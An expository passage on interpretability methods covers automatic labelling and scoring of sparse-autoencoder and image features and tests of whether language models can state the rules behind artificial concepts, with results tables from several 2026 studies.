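To describe a feature in a language model, a researcher usually shows another model texts in which the feature is active and asks for a short description. The researcher then tests whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in new texts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) outlines one scoring method, in which a model estimates the feature's strength from the description and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the true values.

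The choice of examples makes a large difference. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, compared ways of labelling image features with GPT-4.1. The model wrote a label and then used it to predict which new images would activate the feature, with an F1 of 50 for guessing:

| Images shown to the labelling model | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
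| Strongest activations only | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Random choice from the top 10% of activations | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Random choice from the top 50% of activations | 69.5 | 71.2 |

The images that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading; a feature for pale staining, for example, may be most active on empty slides. On generated faces, which have fewer such outliers, choosing the most strongly activating images worked nearly as well as any other choice. Adding images that don't activate the feature helped on all three datasets. Pairs of generated images that differed only in the target concept helped further with faces, where glasses or a hat can easily be removed. These pairs did worse than random images on tissue and satellite pictures, perhaps because concepts such as open water are hard to remove from a picture.

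To check the scoring method, the researchers applied it to linear probes for known facial attributes. Automatic labels scored 85.2 and the correct labels 88.2. So a low score for an unknown feature may mean that the feature matches no simple concept, rather than that its label is poor.

New examples should include near misses. If a feature is active only on sourdough, the label "bread" will pass a test against random texts but fail against texts about baguettes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes texts where a similar feature is active but the target feature isn't, and uses one model to write descriptions and another to test them. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), people used a description to choose between an activating text and a similar non-activating one. With the best labelling method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 out of 50 features.

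Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that when language models both write and grade the labels, their shared errors can go unnoticed. Some faults also don't show up when features are inspected one at a time. For instance, two features might each be active on an arbitrary half of mathematical terms. Each would look like a good feature for mathematics, but a monitor using only one would miss half the cases. Kim and colleagues' software compares labels from three models and scores from three tests, then flags the features most worth a person inspecting. Comparing features with similar directions is a useful check even without the software.

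### Breaking a concept into its defining parts

An embedding's components don't define the concept it represents. A fit for "bachelor" might return "man" and "wedding" without showing that a bachelor must be a man and must not be married. A definition also has to specify which values qualify and how the conditions combine.

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested whether language models can work out such definitions from examples. They used 48 artificial concepts, each defined by a few attributes that could be low, medium or high. A comparable rule for bread might be "sourness is high and saltiness is low or medium". A concept could require all of its conditions, any one of them, or at least a given number. The models received 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the researchers checked that only one rule fit them. Each example had four more attributes than the rule had slots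 for conditions, so the models always had irrelevant attributes to exclude.

Four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters classified new examples with 67–83% accuracy. When the researchers asked the models for the rule and applied it themselves, accuracy was 50–63%. No model ever identified exactly the right attributes. On average, the models listed about seven of the seven or eight available attributes, including most of the irrelevant ones.

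The researchers then gave the models parts of the answer. The table shows how often the stated rule was equivalent to the true one, as a range across the four models:

| Information given | All conditions | Any condition | At least a given number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0–6% | 0% | 0% |
| Examples and relevant attributes | 19–84% | 0% | 0% |
| Examples, attributes and their correct values | 97–100% | 81–100% | 0–100% |
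| The same, with one wrong value added per attribute | 31–97% | 0–38% | 0–16% |

The researchers conclude that models need the attributes and values together. But the models already had the rule for combining the conditions, so for the first two kinds of concept this hint gave them the complete answer, which they only had to repeat. The last row is more informative because the examples were enough to rule out the added values, yet the models usually failed to correct them.

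The models may have classified each new example by comparing it with the labelled ones, as in the exemplar view of concepts, which requires no rule. So the gap between predicting and stating the rule doesn't show that they had the right rule but couldn't express it. With the right rule, they could have classified every new example correctly, but they were wrong 17–33% of the time.

Training closed the gap. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on concepts that required at least a given number of conditions. When they trained it only to state rules, it recovered 96% of new rules, but its predictions fell to chance. When they trained it both to state rules and to make predictions, it recovered 97% and predicted with 98% accuracy. It also recovered 94–98% of the other two kinds of concept, which it had not seen in training.

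Everyday concepts rarely have such exact definitions, so there is often no correct rule to compare with a model's answer. A researcher can still test the model's definition by changing one condition at a time. If a model lists "unmarried" as part of "bachelor", it should classify two otherwise identical men differently when only one is married. If it also lists "young", changing a man's age shows whether that condition affects its judgments or appears only in its definition.
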